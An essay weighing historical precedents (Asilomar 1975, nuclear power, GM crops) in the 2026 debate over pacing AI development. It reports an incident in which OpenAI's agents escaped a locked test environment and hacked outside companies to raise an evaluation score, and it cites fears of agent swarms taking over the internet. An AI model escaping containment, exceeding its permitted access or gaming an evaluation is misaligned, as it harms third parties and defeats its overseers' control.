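# Historical precedents in the debate over AI precaution: Asilomar, nuclear power, GM crops and the Montreal Protocol

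## Precaution, precedent and the argument over slowing AI

Both sides of the debate over whether governments or companies should slow the development of artificial intelligence argue from the history of earlier technologies. They cite four cases most often: the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA (DNA made in the laboratory by joining pieces from different organisms), the stalling of nuclear power, the fight over genetically modified crops, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer. Both sides have used all four as evidence of what will or should happen with AI.

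Much of the debate is about the precautionary principle, the rule that a serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved the harm. It has a weak form and a strong form, and a person can consistently accept the weak form and reject the strong one.

The standard weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". This rule is fairly modest, because whoever invokes it still has to argue that the threat is serious and the remedy is cost-effective. According to GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*, Principle 15 was the first global statement of the precautionary approach. Asilomar, the American nuclear slowdown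 and the Montreal Protocol all came earlier, so the people involved could not have applied it.

The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on developers, who must show that a technology is safe before they can proceed. Drug approval works roughly this way, since a company may not sell a new medicine until it has given the regulator evidence that the medicine is safe and works. Taken literally, the strong form would permit nothing, because nobody can prove that a harm will never occur. In practice, its defenders settle for a threshold of acceptable risk, and the argument is then about who sets it and how low it should be.

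### Two ways to be wrong

A government that decides on a new technology under uncertainty can allow something harmful or block something beneficial. A rule that makes one of these errors rarer usually makes the other more common.

Suppose the technology is harmful with probability *p*. Allowing it causes a loss *H* if it is harmful, and blocking it forfeits a benefit *B* if it is safe. The expected loss is then *pH* from allowing it and (1 − *p*)*B* from blocking it, so blocking is better whenever *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm would be nine times as large as the benefit, the threshold is 10%, so blocking can be justified well before harm is proven. This is the reasoning behind the weak form. Under the strong form, regulators fix the acceptable *p* in advance and ignore *B*, and critics of precaution object to this.

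Both camps in the AI debate could accept the formula and still disagree about every quantity in it. The formula also leaves out time. A moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a kind of work, means losing only the benefits of the months it lasts, and people may learn enough in those months to revise *p*. Opponents reply that temporary restraints tend to become permanent through what they call the regulatory ratchet, in which regulators keep tightening safety rules and almost never relax them, so costs only rise.

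Blocking a cure is also a harder error to see than allowing a harmful product, because the product's victims can be identified, while people who die of the disease don't know that a treatment might have existed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and now the best-known advocate of slowing down, is personally aware of the harm a delayed cure can do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that medicine learned to cure a few years later.

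People who want AI slowed mostly cite Asilomar and the Montreal Protocol, and people who don't mostly cite nuclear power and GM crops, though there are exceptions for all four. At Asilomar, biologists who had halted some of their own experiments worked out safety rules for resuming them, and people cite the meeting as proof that researchers can restrain themselves before an accident forces them to. In the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut the production of CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators. Advocates of an AI treaty cite it as proof that states can put binding limits on a profitable industry in time. Orders for new reactors largely stopped in the United States and several other countries, which critics of regulation cite as proof that excessive caution can cripple a clean and useful technology. European governments kept most GM crops out of their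 fields while American farmers planted them widely, and people conclude from this that fear can deny the world a good product without evidence of harm.

### From a pause to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories carried on. The signatories wrote that society had "hit pause" on other dangerous technologies, and cited as precedents human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them) and eugenics. They did not cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, nuclear power, GM crops or the Montreal Protocol. The letter mentions Asilomar only in connection with a set of AI principles from a 2017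 meeting at the same Californian conference centre.

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense at the time. He asked, "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so gaining extra time is now worthwhile.

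An incident at OpenAI changed the mood. On July 21, 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, all to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

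A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gave the early count of signatures, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by the start of August. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed. In a one-sentence request, which SmarterX reproduced, the signatories asked Washington to back international work on the technical tools and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They left open whether anyone should use those tools and rules to slow down. The request contains no historical precedent.

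"Pacing" has since become the standard term for deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capabilities without stopping all work. Amodei's September essay set out a plan for it. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because the July incident looked to him like a preview of something worse. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. His precedent for the embedded evaluators was banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

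The other large laboratories quickly agreed. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period.

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the programme into an outline for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and pacing in general. On the same day OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on capability. Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop advanced AI first. Asilomar is therefore an imperfect precedent for his position, since the biologists did stop some of their experiments.

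In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, on American public radio in October, Fountain (2026) asked whether AI leaders could follow the example of gene scientists. Fountain described the difficulty as a collective action problem, in which no one wants to slow down unless everyone does.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, does not accept that there is such a problem. He answered the September essay with "go ahead, you guys are the frontier" (quoted in Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said that companies were responsible for safety themselves. A harsher charge is "regulatory capture", in which an industry or its leading firms gain control of the rules and use them to their own advantage. Amodei acknowledges in the September essay that Anthropic faces this accusation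 because it supports regulation.

Critics who want more regulation share a version of this worry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that an unregulated race is dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for denying the need for regulation and is also unwilling to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

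A firm bent on regulatory capture would normally want a federal law to protect it from stricter state laws and from lawsuits. Amodei turns down both protections in passages quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states may exceed, and he says that complying with it should not shield a company from liability. This is real evidence against the crude version of the capture charge. A subtler version remains plausible, because audits and resident evaluators may burden a small challenger more than Anthropic. Both versions concern motive, and a company can have a selfish reason for describing a real danger. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks even Anthropic's standard of safety is "woefully inadequate".

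### What scholars have taken from the nuclear case

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Hatz, who studies peace and conflict at Uppsala University, searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language texts that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" or "atoms for peace", then checked the reference lists of the works she found. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory. She excluded works that engaged only superficially with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI.

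The works fall into four problem areas. The first is the early years of a transformative technology, such as when Leó Szilárd and other physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret. The second is strategy between rival powers. One proposal here adapts mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a standoff in which states deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening the infrastructure it would need. The third is international institutions and treaties, where there are many proposals for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency and about as many doubts. The fourth and newest is domestic safety regulation.

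Hatz's central finding is that a precedent can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts, as deterrence theory does, or warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it looked like a way to lock in American dominance, and a plan that froze one country's lead in AI could meet similar resistance. A precedent can also make bolder options respectable. Statesmen once seriously discussed handing the most dangerous technology in the world to an international body, which makes a comparable proposal for AI harder to dismiss.

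This seems right, with two reservations. First, Hatz selected works whose authors had already found the nuclear comparison worth using, so her finding that it is useful is not very surprising. Second, the three uses she describes are all ways to generate ideas. The Baruch Plan may widen the range of things people are willing to discuss, but its history gives no reason to expect such a plan to succeed. The claim that "caution killed nuclear power, so it will kill AI" is a prediction, and its reliability depends heavily on how similar the two cases are.

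Most of the 43 works concern weapons and arms control, not power stations. The exceptions are mainly in the group on domestic regulation, and they treat nuclear safety rules as a model. One recommendation is "affirmative safety", under which AI developers would have to demonstrate that their work keeps certain risks below preset thresholds. This is close to the strong form of the precautionary principle, and Hatz calls it a cornerstone of modern nuclear safety regulation. Critics of precaution, by contrast, commonly blame the same style of regulation for the nuclear industry's decline. A review of governance proposals cannot settle whether they are right, because that depends on the economics of reactors.

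### Three questions for a precedent

Anyone who draws a lesson for AI from a past technology relies on three claims, any of which can be false even if the other two are true.

Famous episodes get simpler with retelling. A meeting is remembered as a triumph of foresight, and a technology that slowly declined for commercial reasons is said to have been killed off. The record sometimes supports the simpler version, but in other cases the participants themselves disputed it at the time.

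A good or bad result after a restriction doesn't prove that the restriction caused it. Showing that requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way. A reactor programme might have shrunk without new safety rules, and manufacturers might have given up a chemical anyway once they had a substitute to sell.

A precedent's relevance to AI depends mainly on whether AI shares the features that produced the outcome. If a treaty on refrigerants worked because a handful of companies made them, the relevant questions are how many companies make frontier AI and how easily others could join them. Other differences between refrigerants and language models hardly matter. Hatz lists differences between AI and nuclear technology that recur in the nuclear literature: AI is software, private firms dominate it, it changes very fast, outsiders find it hard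 to monitor, and no event like Hiroshima has produced a consensus about its dangers. Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 may have weakened the last difference, at least among the people who run the laboratories.

The question about causes is usually the hardest, and with a single case it may have no firm answer. Hatz repeats two cautions from the works she reviewed: history offers no direct counterfactuals, and a sample of one, drawn from a record with its own biases, supports very little. For example, no engineered microbe from a recombinant DNA laboratory has caused an epidemic since 1975. We would expect this if the containment rules (physical barriers and weakened host organisms that keep an engineered organism from spreading) had prevented one, but also if the experiments were never dangerous. Because the absence of an epidemic is almost as likely under one explanation as the other,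 it is only weak evidence of whether the precaution was needed.

People remember these four cases because something dramatic happened or conspicuously failed to happen. They rarely remember a dull safety rule that cost little and may have prevented harm, or a product that its inventor quietly dropped. The four cases are therefore not a representative sample of technologies that met with caution, and counting two successes against two failures would not show how often caution is worthwhile.

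These problems have partial remedies. Comparing countries that regulated the same technology differently can provide a rough substitute for the missing counterfactual. Letters and minutes from the time show what people feared before they knew the outcome. Dates can at least rule out a cause. For example, if reactor orders were already falling before a safety rule took effect, that rule did not start the decline.

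## Asilomar, 1975: scientists pause their own research

Many letters and minutes from the Asilomar conference survive, and the organisers taped the sessions. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reconstructs the meeting day by day from the tapes, archives and interviews. Fredrickson was hardly neutral, since he ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, during the dispute that followed, but he reports the quarrels as fully as the agreement.

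### The letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned to object. Nobody knew whether the virus could cause cancer in people, and a gut bacterium might spread it to many people. Berg consulted colleagues and then put that part of the work on hold.

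By June 1973 the worry had spread to the whole field. At a conference that month, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the cut ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. The enzyme made it easy to join genes from different organisms, which had been slow, specialised work. The biologists in the audience voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy gave the job to Berg.

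His committee answered in July 1974. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, eleven signatories in all, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- making new plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another) that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have
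- linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

They asked colleagues to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. They also wanted NIH to set up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

The signatories wrote that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they accepted that the halt would prevent some worthwhile experiments. This is the weak form of the precautionary principle. The halt was to last only until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards. Nobody had the power to enforce it, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all researchers observed it, and it was the first voluntary moratorium in science.

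### The meeting

About 150 scientists, some 90 of them American, met at Asilomar, on the California coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. A few lawyers also attended, as did sixteen journalists who had agreed not to file stories until the meeting ended.

The scientists were experts on genes, and they soon found that they did not know enough about infectious disease to judge the danger. When a panel on plasmids presented a long scheme of restrictions, Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with real epidemics, demanded a show of hands from panel members who had ever handled organisms that could cause one. They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they had too little experience. Fredrickson also points out that the scientists were well aware that the experiments they feared were the ones most likely to tell them whether the fear was justified.

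James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter, but now he called for an end to the moratorium without the restrictions the panel wanted. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked him what had changed in six months.

Participants resolved the impasse by matching containment to estimated risk, so that work could resume before anyone had settled how dangerous it was. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, led a session on weakened host organisms, and the final recommendations combined these with physical barriers. They set out four levels of precaution for increasingly hazardous experiments, and a further class of experiments that nobody should do yet. The rankings were mostly guesswork. One panel assigned the top hazard class to every experiment that inserted random pieces of an animal's genome, which dismayed researchers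 who had no access to the few high-containment laboratories.

A policy based on guesswork can still be a good one here, as an extension of the earlier formula shows. Suppose containment keeps the benefit and cuts the probability of harm to a fraction *r* of what it was, but adds a loss *C*. The expected loss from allowing the technology then changes from *pH* to *rpH* + *C*. At the 10% threshold in the earlier example, allowing and blocking each lose 0.9*B*. Containment that halves the risk and adds a loss equal to a tenth of the benefit reduces the expected loss from allowing to 0.55*B*. When the added loss is this small, people who disagree quite widely about *p* can still agree on what to do.

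The scientists also had self-interested reasons to agree. On the third evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained what could happen to them in court if their work hurt someone, and suggested in passing that the secretary of labor might write their rules. The organisers spent the night drafting a statement. The next morning Brenner proposed a vote on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over", which passed overwhelmingly. Only four or five people voted against the statement as a whole. They included Watson and Boyer's collaborator Stanley Cohen, who protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording.

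### Rules that loosened

NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules the following day. In 1976 NIH turned it into formal guidelines, which were binding on everyone it funded. Companies didn't have to follow them, but David Baltimore, another of the organisers, later recalled that everyone in industry did.

Most of the public argument came after the conference. Over the next few years opponents went to court to stop the research, and Congress and several towns drafted bills to control it. In the summer of 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, held hearings in a packed room where one protester's sign read "No recombination without representation!" The mayor compared the research to releasing Frankenstein bugs into the sewer. The city temporarily banned the work and referred the question to a review board of mostly non-scientists, who spent months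 writing their own guidelines. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* credits those guidelines with helping to make Cambridge a world capital of biotechnology. Harvard and MIT presumably contributed more, but the board certainly didn't drive the industry away.

The feared organisms never appeared. Participants at a 1977 meeting concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ, and at the end of 1978 NIH substantially relaxed its rules for the first time. By 2015 the rules placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research, and high-school students were doing some of the experiments.

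Anyone who believes in the regulatory ratchet has to explain why these rules were loosened. The participants had expected the rules to loosen as evidence came in, and had asked for frequent review. Loosening them was easier because they were conditions on grants, which an agency can revise much more easily than Congress can revise a statute. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate who voted against the statement, had worried about the recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". Believers in the ratchet can also reply that these regulators were scientists with strong reasons to loosen their own rules. So Asilomar is decent evidence that precautionary rules can be temporary, but weaker evidence that laws of the kind Amodei now proposes for AI would be.

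### From biologists to AI researchers

AI researchers began to meet at Asilomar as well as cite it as a precedent. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, held a panel there on AI's long-term future, choosing the site to recall the 1975 conference. The panellists mostly doubted that machines would escape human control, and they called for no moratorium.

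The most careful attempt to learn from the case came six years later from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI wanted to check whether the "basic story" of far-sighted scientists was true. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) drew on the participants' own writings, histories (chiefly Sheldon Krimsky's *Genetic Alchemy*), and interviews with Berg, Baltimore, the Harvard geneticist George Church, and Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

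Berger listed what made work on AI risk look unpromising to him. The danger was unlike earlier ones and complicated to predict, and few eminent scientists worried about it. The proposed remedies would be useless if the danger were not real, there was little feedback on whether they were working, and people were preparing fifteen years or more ahead. Grace wanted to know whether a well-known success had shared these handicaps, and she found that Asilomar had shared several. The risks were fairly new, hard to reason about and too serious to learn about by making mistakes, and the response was mostly specific to those risks. But eminent scientists had led the effort, and the dangers they discussed came from experiments that people could already do.

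In 2015 those two differences made Asilomar a poor guide to AI. Both have since shrunk considerably. Leading AI researchers and the heads of the largest laboratories now say they are worried, and Amodei fears a danger within a year. By Berger's criteria, Asilomar now resembles the AI case much more closely than when Grace compared them.

Grace judged Asilomar a mixed success. The moratorium held and the guidelines spread. Laboratory safety improved, which was badly needed when biologists were still sucking virus cultures into glass tubes by mouth. But the conference "probably did not avert the dangers it set out to avert", because there was hardly any danger to avert. It is unclear whether the rules would have worked against a real danger, and the weakened *E. coli* turned out to be hardier than its designers thought. Grace also makes a point that the formula above leaves out. Suppose organisms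 escape about once a month, and new precautions halve the chance. That halves the harm if each escape gives people a stomach ache, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, it only delays the disaster by about a month on average. People who fear an irreversible loss of control over AI should therefore take little comfort from safety measures that only make accidents rarer.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 pause letter, held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar that produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, grouped under research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. The principles are voluntary and mostly general. Quartz pointed out that the AI meeting produced only principles, whereas the biologists had agreed on which experiments were hazardous and how to limit the hazards. The AI meeting also had no equivalent of NIH to enforce its principles.

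Fountain's October 2026 comparison centers on a collective action problem. The biologists faced one too, because anyone who kept working could have published first. Grace attributes their success mainly to informal pressure in a small field, where everyone wanted to impress the people asking for the halt. NIH used its funding to enforce the guidelines only later.

### Three accounts of the meeting

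Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, describes three competing accounts of the conference, according to Cernea Clark's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (2025). In one, it was a model of ethical self-government; in another, a needless disruption that harmed science; and in the third, an elitist and self-serving attempt to avoid outside regulation.

Advocates of slowing AI tell the first account, which dates from the meeting itself. On the opening day, before the scientists had decided anything, the Washington lawyer Harold Green told them that their moratorium would be a moral precedent. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) treats this public side as central, because by discussing responsibility in front of witnesses, the scientists were also taking it. Alexander Capron, another lawyer who spoke in 1975, later wrote, in an essay reposted by the Center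 for Genetics and Society, that the moratorium was unprecedented "but it worked". People who cite Asilomar in debates about AI often conflate whether the moratorium held, which it did, with whether it protected anyone.

The second account suits people who think that fears about AI are speculative and that acting on them will only delay good work. Watson put their case most bluntly when he heckled a discussion of accidental escapes with "we can't even measure the fucking risks!" (Cobb, 2025, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*). Boyer called the conference a nightmare, and Cohen disliked its "almost religious fervor".

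Watson was right that nobody could measure the risks, and this is a fair objection to a scheme with four finely graded levels of precaution. But that doesn't mean the risks were small, and he had known just as little about them when he signed the letter. Brenner's answer was no better, because he asked whether anyone believed the work could be done "with absolutely no hazard". No laboratory work could pass that test, and applying it leads straight to the strong form of the precautionary principle.

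Fredrickson thinks that critics should judge the conference without hindsight, which means not mentioning the hazards that never appeared or the benefits that followed. That is fair to the participants, who knew about neither. But people who use Asilomar as a precedent also want to know how often this sort of fear turns out to be justified, and the outcome is evidence about that. Asilomar is one case in which eminent scientists were worried about their own work and the danger was close to nil.

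In the AI debate, the third account suits both Karpf and the opponents of regulation who talk of regulatory capture. A good deal of evidence supports it. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the organisers' own summary, says the participants were particularly concerned with whether the pause should end. Science for the People, a group that included molecular biologists, sent an open letter asking that the moratorium continue until the public had a say, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. Cobb writes that the participants settled on reform because they feared that federal rules would be harsher.

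Cobb also writes that a few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key technique of genetic engineering developed by Cohen and Boyer. Both men had signed the 1974 letter. Cobb thinks the whole exercise would have looked like a way of getting rich quick if the news had come out. The episode shows how easily an undisclosed interest could have wrecked public trust in the safety rules, but it doesn't show that the rules were insincere. The two inventors were among the conference's angriest critics, which doesn't fit well with the self-serving account.

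Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the trust did not last. He thinks self-regulation secured scientists' autonomy in the short run, but that "ultimately it has engendered reactive distrust". The claim about autonomy is well supported, since no federal law on the research ever passed. The claim about distrust is harder to establish, because many Americans already distrusted scientists in 1975 over the Vietnam War, pesticides and the atom bomb. The best evidence for Hurlbut may be Cambridge, where involving ordinary citizens produced workable rules and no lasting ban, which suggests that scientists had less to fear from the public than they thought.

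Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, extend this criticism to AI. They argue that the 2017 principles repeated the faults of 1975, above all the assumption that the people who build a technology should set the terms on which everyone else debates it. They consider the later effort worse because it was led by wealthy people with a financial interest in AI, rather than by publicly funded scientists. They also accuse the Future of Life Institute of promoting longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority, at the expense of addressing harms that AI is already causing.

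Their point about who attended is fair, and it also applies to the 2026 plans for pacing, which have come largely from AI laboratories. Their complaint about speculative dangers is weaker. They contrast AI doomsaying with the concrete laboratory hazards of 1975, but those hazards were also speculative, because nobody had seen one. Since OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, loss of control is no longer only a distant worry.

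Berg defended the conference for the rest of his life. He called its guidelines "remarkably effective", and he told Grace that the scientists' openness had won them public trust they would not have had if someone else had raised the alarm. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) opens with his reluctance to say whether he regretted raising the alarm himself. He also thought the method had limits. It suited technical questions that experts could settle, and he warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late".

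In February 2025 Campos and others tried to answer the critics with a meeting at the same site called "The Spirit of Asilomar". They invited about 300 people from six continents, including activists, artists, social scientists and members of Indigenous communities. The subjects included AI in biotechnology, biological weapons, and engineered organisms meant to live outside the laboratory, such as the crack-repairing bacteria in concrete that Greenfieldboyce (2025) describes. The participants published 27 separate "entreaties", each needing support from only about a tenth of them, and never voted on a common set of rules. The 1975 meeting had excluded most of the people with a stake in the outcome, and it had one narrow question that participants could settle by a show of hands. A broad public process for AI would probably be fairer but slower, which is a problem for anyone who thinks there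 are only months left to act.

### How far the comparison holds

Only a handful of laboratories could do the contested experiments in 1975, and public money paid for most of them. Martin Rees, the British astronomer, suspects that a voluntary consensus would be harder to reach today because fields are larger and competition and commercial pressure are stronger. For AI, money may be a bigger obstacle than the number of laboratories, since only a few companies train the most powerful models and the four biggest have already endorsed a slower pace. A biologist who paused risked losing a discovery to a rival, while an AI company that pauses risks losing revenue and investors. No single funder can make all of that company's competitors pause too.

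The biologists also knew roughly when their halt would end. It covered two types of experiment and lasted about seven months, until a meeting that the 1974 letter had already called for. Asilomar is therefore a better precedent for a short pause with a fixed task than for pacing, the open-ended restraint that Amodei wants.

The largest gap is misuse. Baltimore announced at the opening session that the meeting would not deal with military uses, so the scientists planned only for accidents. On the last day, a Soviet delegate said that a politically divided world could still hold an undivided scientific community. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of the delegation were involved in it. Nothing agreed at Asilomar could have detected or restrained that programme. Opponents of an AI slowdown who worry about China can fairly cite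 this, and so can people who want any agreement to include inspections.

Cobb argues that the time to debate whether to develop a technology is before it becomes a commercial reality. For AI, he says, that time has passed, and little can be done "until the negative aspects become overwhelming". Berg's recollections give him some support. Berg thought that Congress and the public lost interest in banning recombinant DNA research once they saw that it might make money. But this is a claim about bans, and Cobb stretches it to cover regulation in general. According to Grace, biotechnology companies followed the NIH guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, because they had more money to spend on safety and strong incentives to comply. So commercial interests seem to have made it easier to do the research safely, even though they made it harder to stop.

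## Nuclear power and GM crops: was caution to blame?

Opponents of an AI slowdown prefer cases in which the caution lasted. They argue that it deprived people of technologies that worked, and that the unseen losses were enormous. In their account, people died from coal smoke because utilities cancelled reactors, and children went blind because governments did not approve a new kind of rice.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote that the precautionary principle was invented to stop the large-scale building of civilian nuclear power. He called this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that any slowing "will cost lives" and that allowing deaths that AI could have prevented is "a form of murder".

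His account of the principle's origin is wrong. The principle came from West German environmental policy in the early 1970s, which was mainly concerned with air pollution. But his argument doesn't depend on that claim, since regulators can be too cautious without a principle to cite. Even some of his critics accept much of the argument. Matthew Yglesias, in Slow Boring's *The techno optimists fallacy*, agrees that activists increased the regulatory burden so much that nuclear power became unprofitable, though he adds that fission can be dangerous.

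Germany provides unusually clear evidence of the hidden harm because its government closed existing reactors, so construction costs don't complicate the analysis. It shut about half of its nuclear capacity after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data on power stations to estimate how they would have run without the closures. Coal and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the extra air pollution caused about 1,100 deaths a year.

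In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger blames the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has licensed American reactors since 1975, because it kept tightening regulation "until building new nuclear power plants became uneconomical". Like Andreessen, he thinks this probably slowed economic growth, but he wants to show that a society can stop a technology and carry on. He imagines telling someone in 1978 that no nuclear plant started after that year would open in the country until 2023. That person might have predicted a nuclear war or a police state, and neither happened. Heninger concludes that a long halt to AI would not require a worldwide police state, contrary to what some opponents of a pause claim.

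### How a ratchet raises costs

*Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), from the Washington think tank IFP, describes how changing safety rules raised the cost of American plants. Until the 1990s, a utility needed one licence to build a plant and another to run it, and it could get the first with an incomplete design. Engineers kept discovering new ways for reactors to fail, and regulators applied the resulting rules to plants that were already half finished. The number of official guides on design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Crews had to tear out completed work and often change the systems around it. Contractors couldn't predict how much work a plant would need, so they charged their costs plus a fee, which gave them little reason to economise.

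Delay then added interest. Suppose a plant costs *C* before interest, and the utility borrows an equal share at the end of each of *T* years at an annual rate *r*. On completion it owes (*C*/*T*) × ((1 + *r*)^*T* − 1)/*r*. At 10%, a plant that takes four years costs 1.16*C* and one that takes twelve years costs 1.78*C*. By the industry's own estimate, the changes of the 1970s also roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour that a plant needed. If *C* doubles too, the twelve-year plant costs about three times as much as the original four-year one. These durations are realistic, since the fastest builders needed four years in the late 1960s and three-quarters of American reactors took between ten and fifteen.

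For regulation to work as a ratchet, it also has to be hard to loosen. IFP quotes a good example from *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, by the NRC's historians J. Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock. In 1990 the NRC tried to exempt materials with very low radioactivity from its controls so that it could concentrate on larger dangers. Citizens at public meetings demanded that the commissioners resign or face criminal charges, five states banned the waste from their landfills, and the NRC gave up. The scientists who relaxed the recombinant DNA rules faced much less resistance.

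There were good reasons for many of the new rules. Early designers had ignored earthquakes and tornadoes, and analysts had thought a meltdown extremely unlikely until Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down in 1979. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, makes a similar point in *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy*. Some standards followed real events, such as a 1975 fire in a cable room at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Nobody knows whether the stricter rules were worth their cost.

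### What else went wrong

American utilities ordered reactors in the early 1970s expecting electricity demand to keep growing by about 7% a year. After the 1973 oil shock, growth fell by more than half. Utilities were already cancelling reactors in large numbers before Three Mile Island, so the accident cannot have started the decline. Regulation could still have contributed, because the rules had been multiplying since the start of the decade.

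A pseudonymous blogger, transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation*, compares the effects of regulation, weak demand and cheap gas, and declines to rank them. France is the best evidence that weak demand mattered. In 1988 its reactors ran at an average of 61% of capacity, so it had little reason to build more. Cheap gas doesn't explain nuclear power's problems in the 1970s, when the industry expected gas to run out. Gas matters more for the 2000s, when the NRC licensed fourteen new reactors and utilities built only two, with heavy support from government loans. The blogger suspects that the 2008 financial crisis did more damage than gas, because it stopped demand from growing. NRC approval was not the immediate obstacle to building the fourteen reactors, although the agency's rules had already helped to set their price.

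Builders also managed the work badly. In a 1980 survey that IFP cites, craft workers at nuclear sites lost about eleven hours a week waiting for materials and tools, eight to crowding and poor coordination between crews, and just under six to redoing work. New rules most obviously cause rework, the smallest of these losses, though they also disrupt schedules. In *Technology and Transformation in the American Electric Utility Industry* (1989), Richard Hirsh, a historian of American electricity, traces the trouble to the 1960s, when manufacturers were selling ever larger plants before they had learned much from running the smaller ones.

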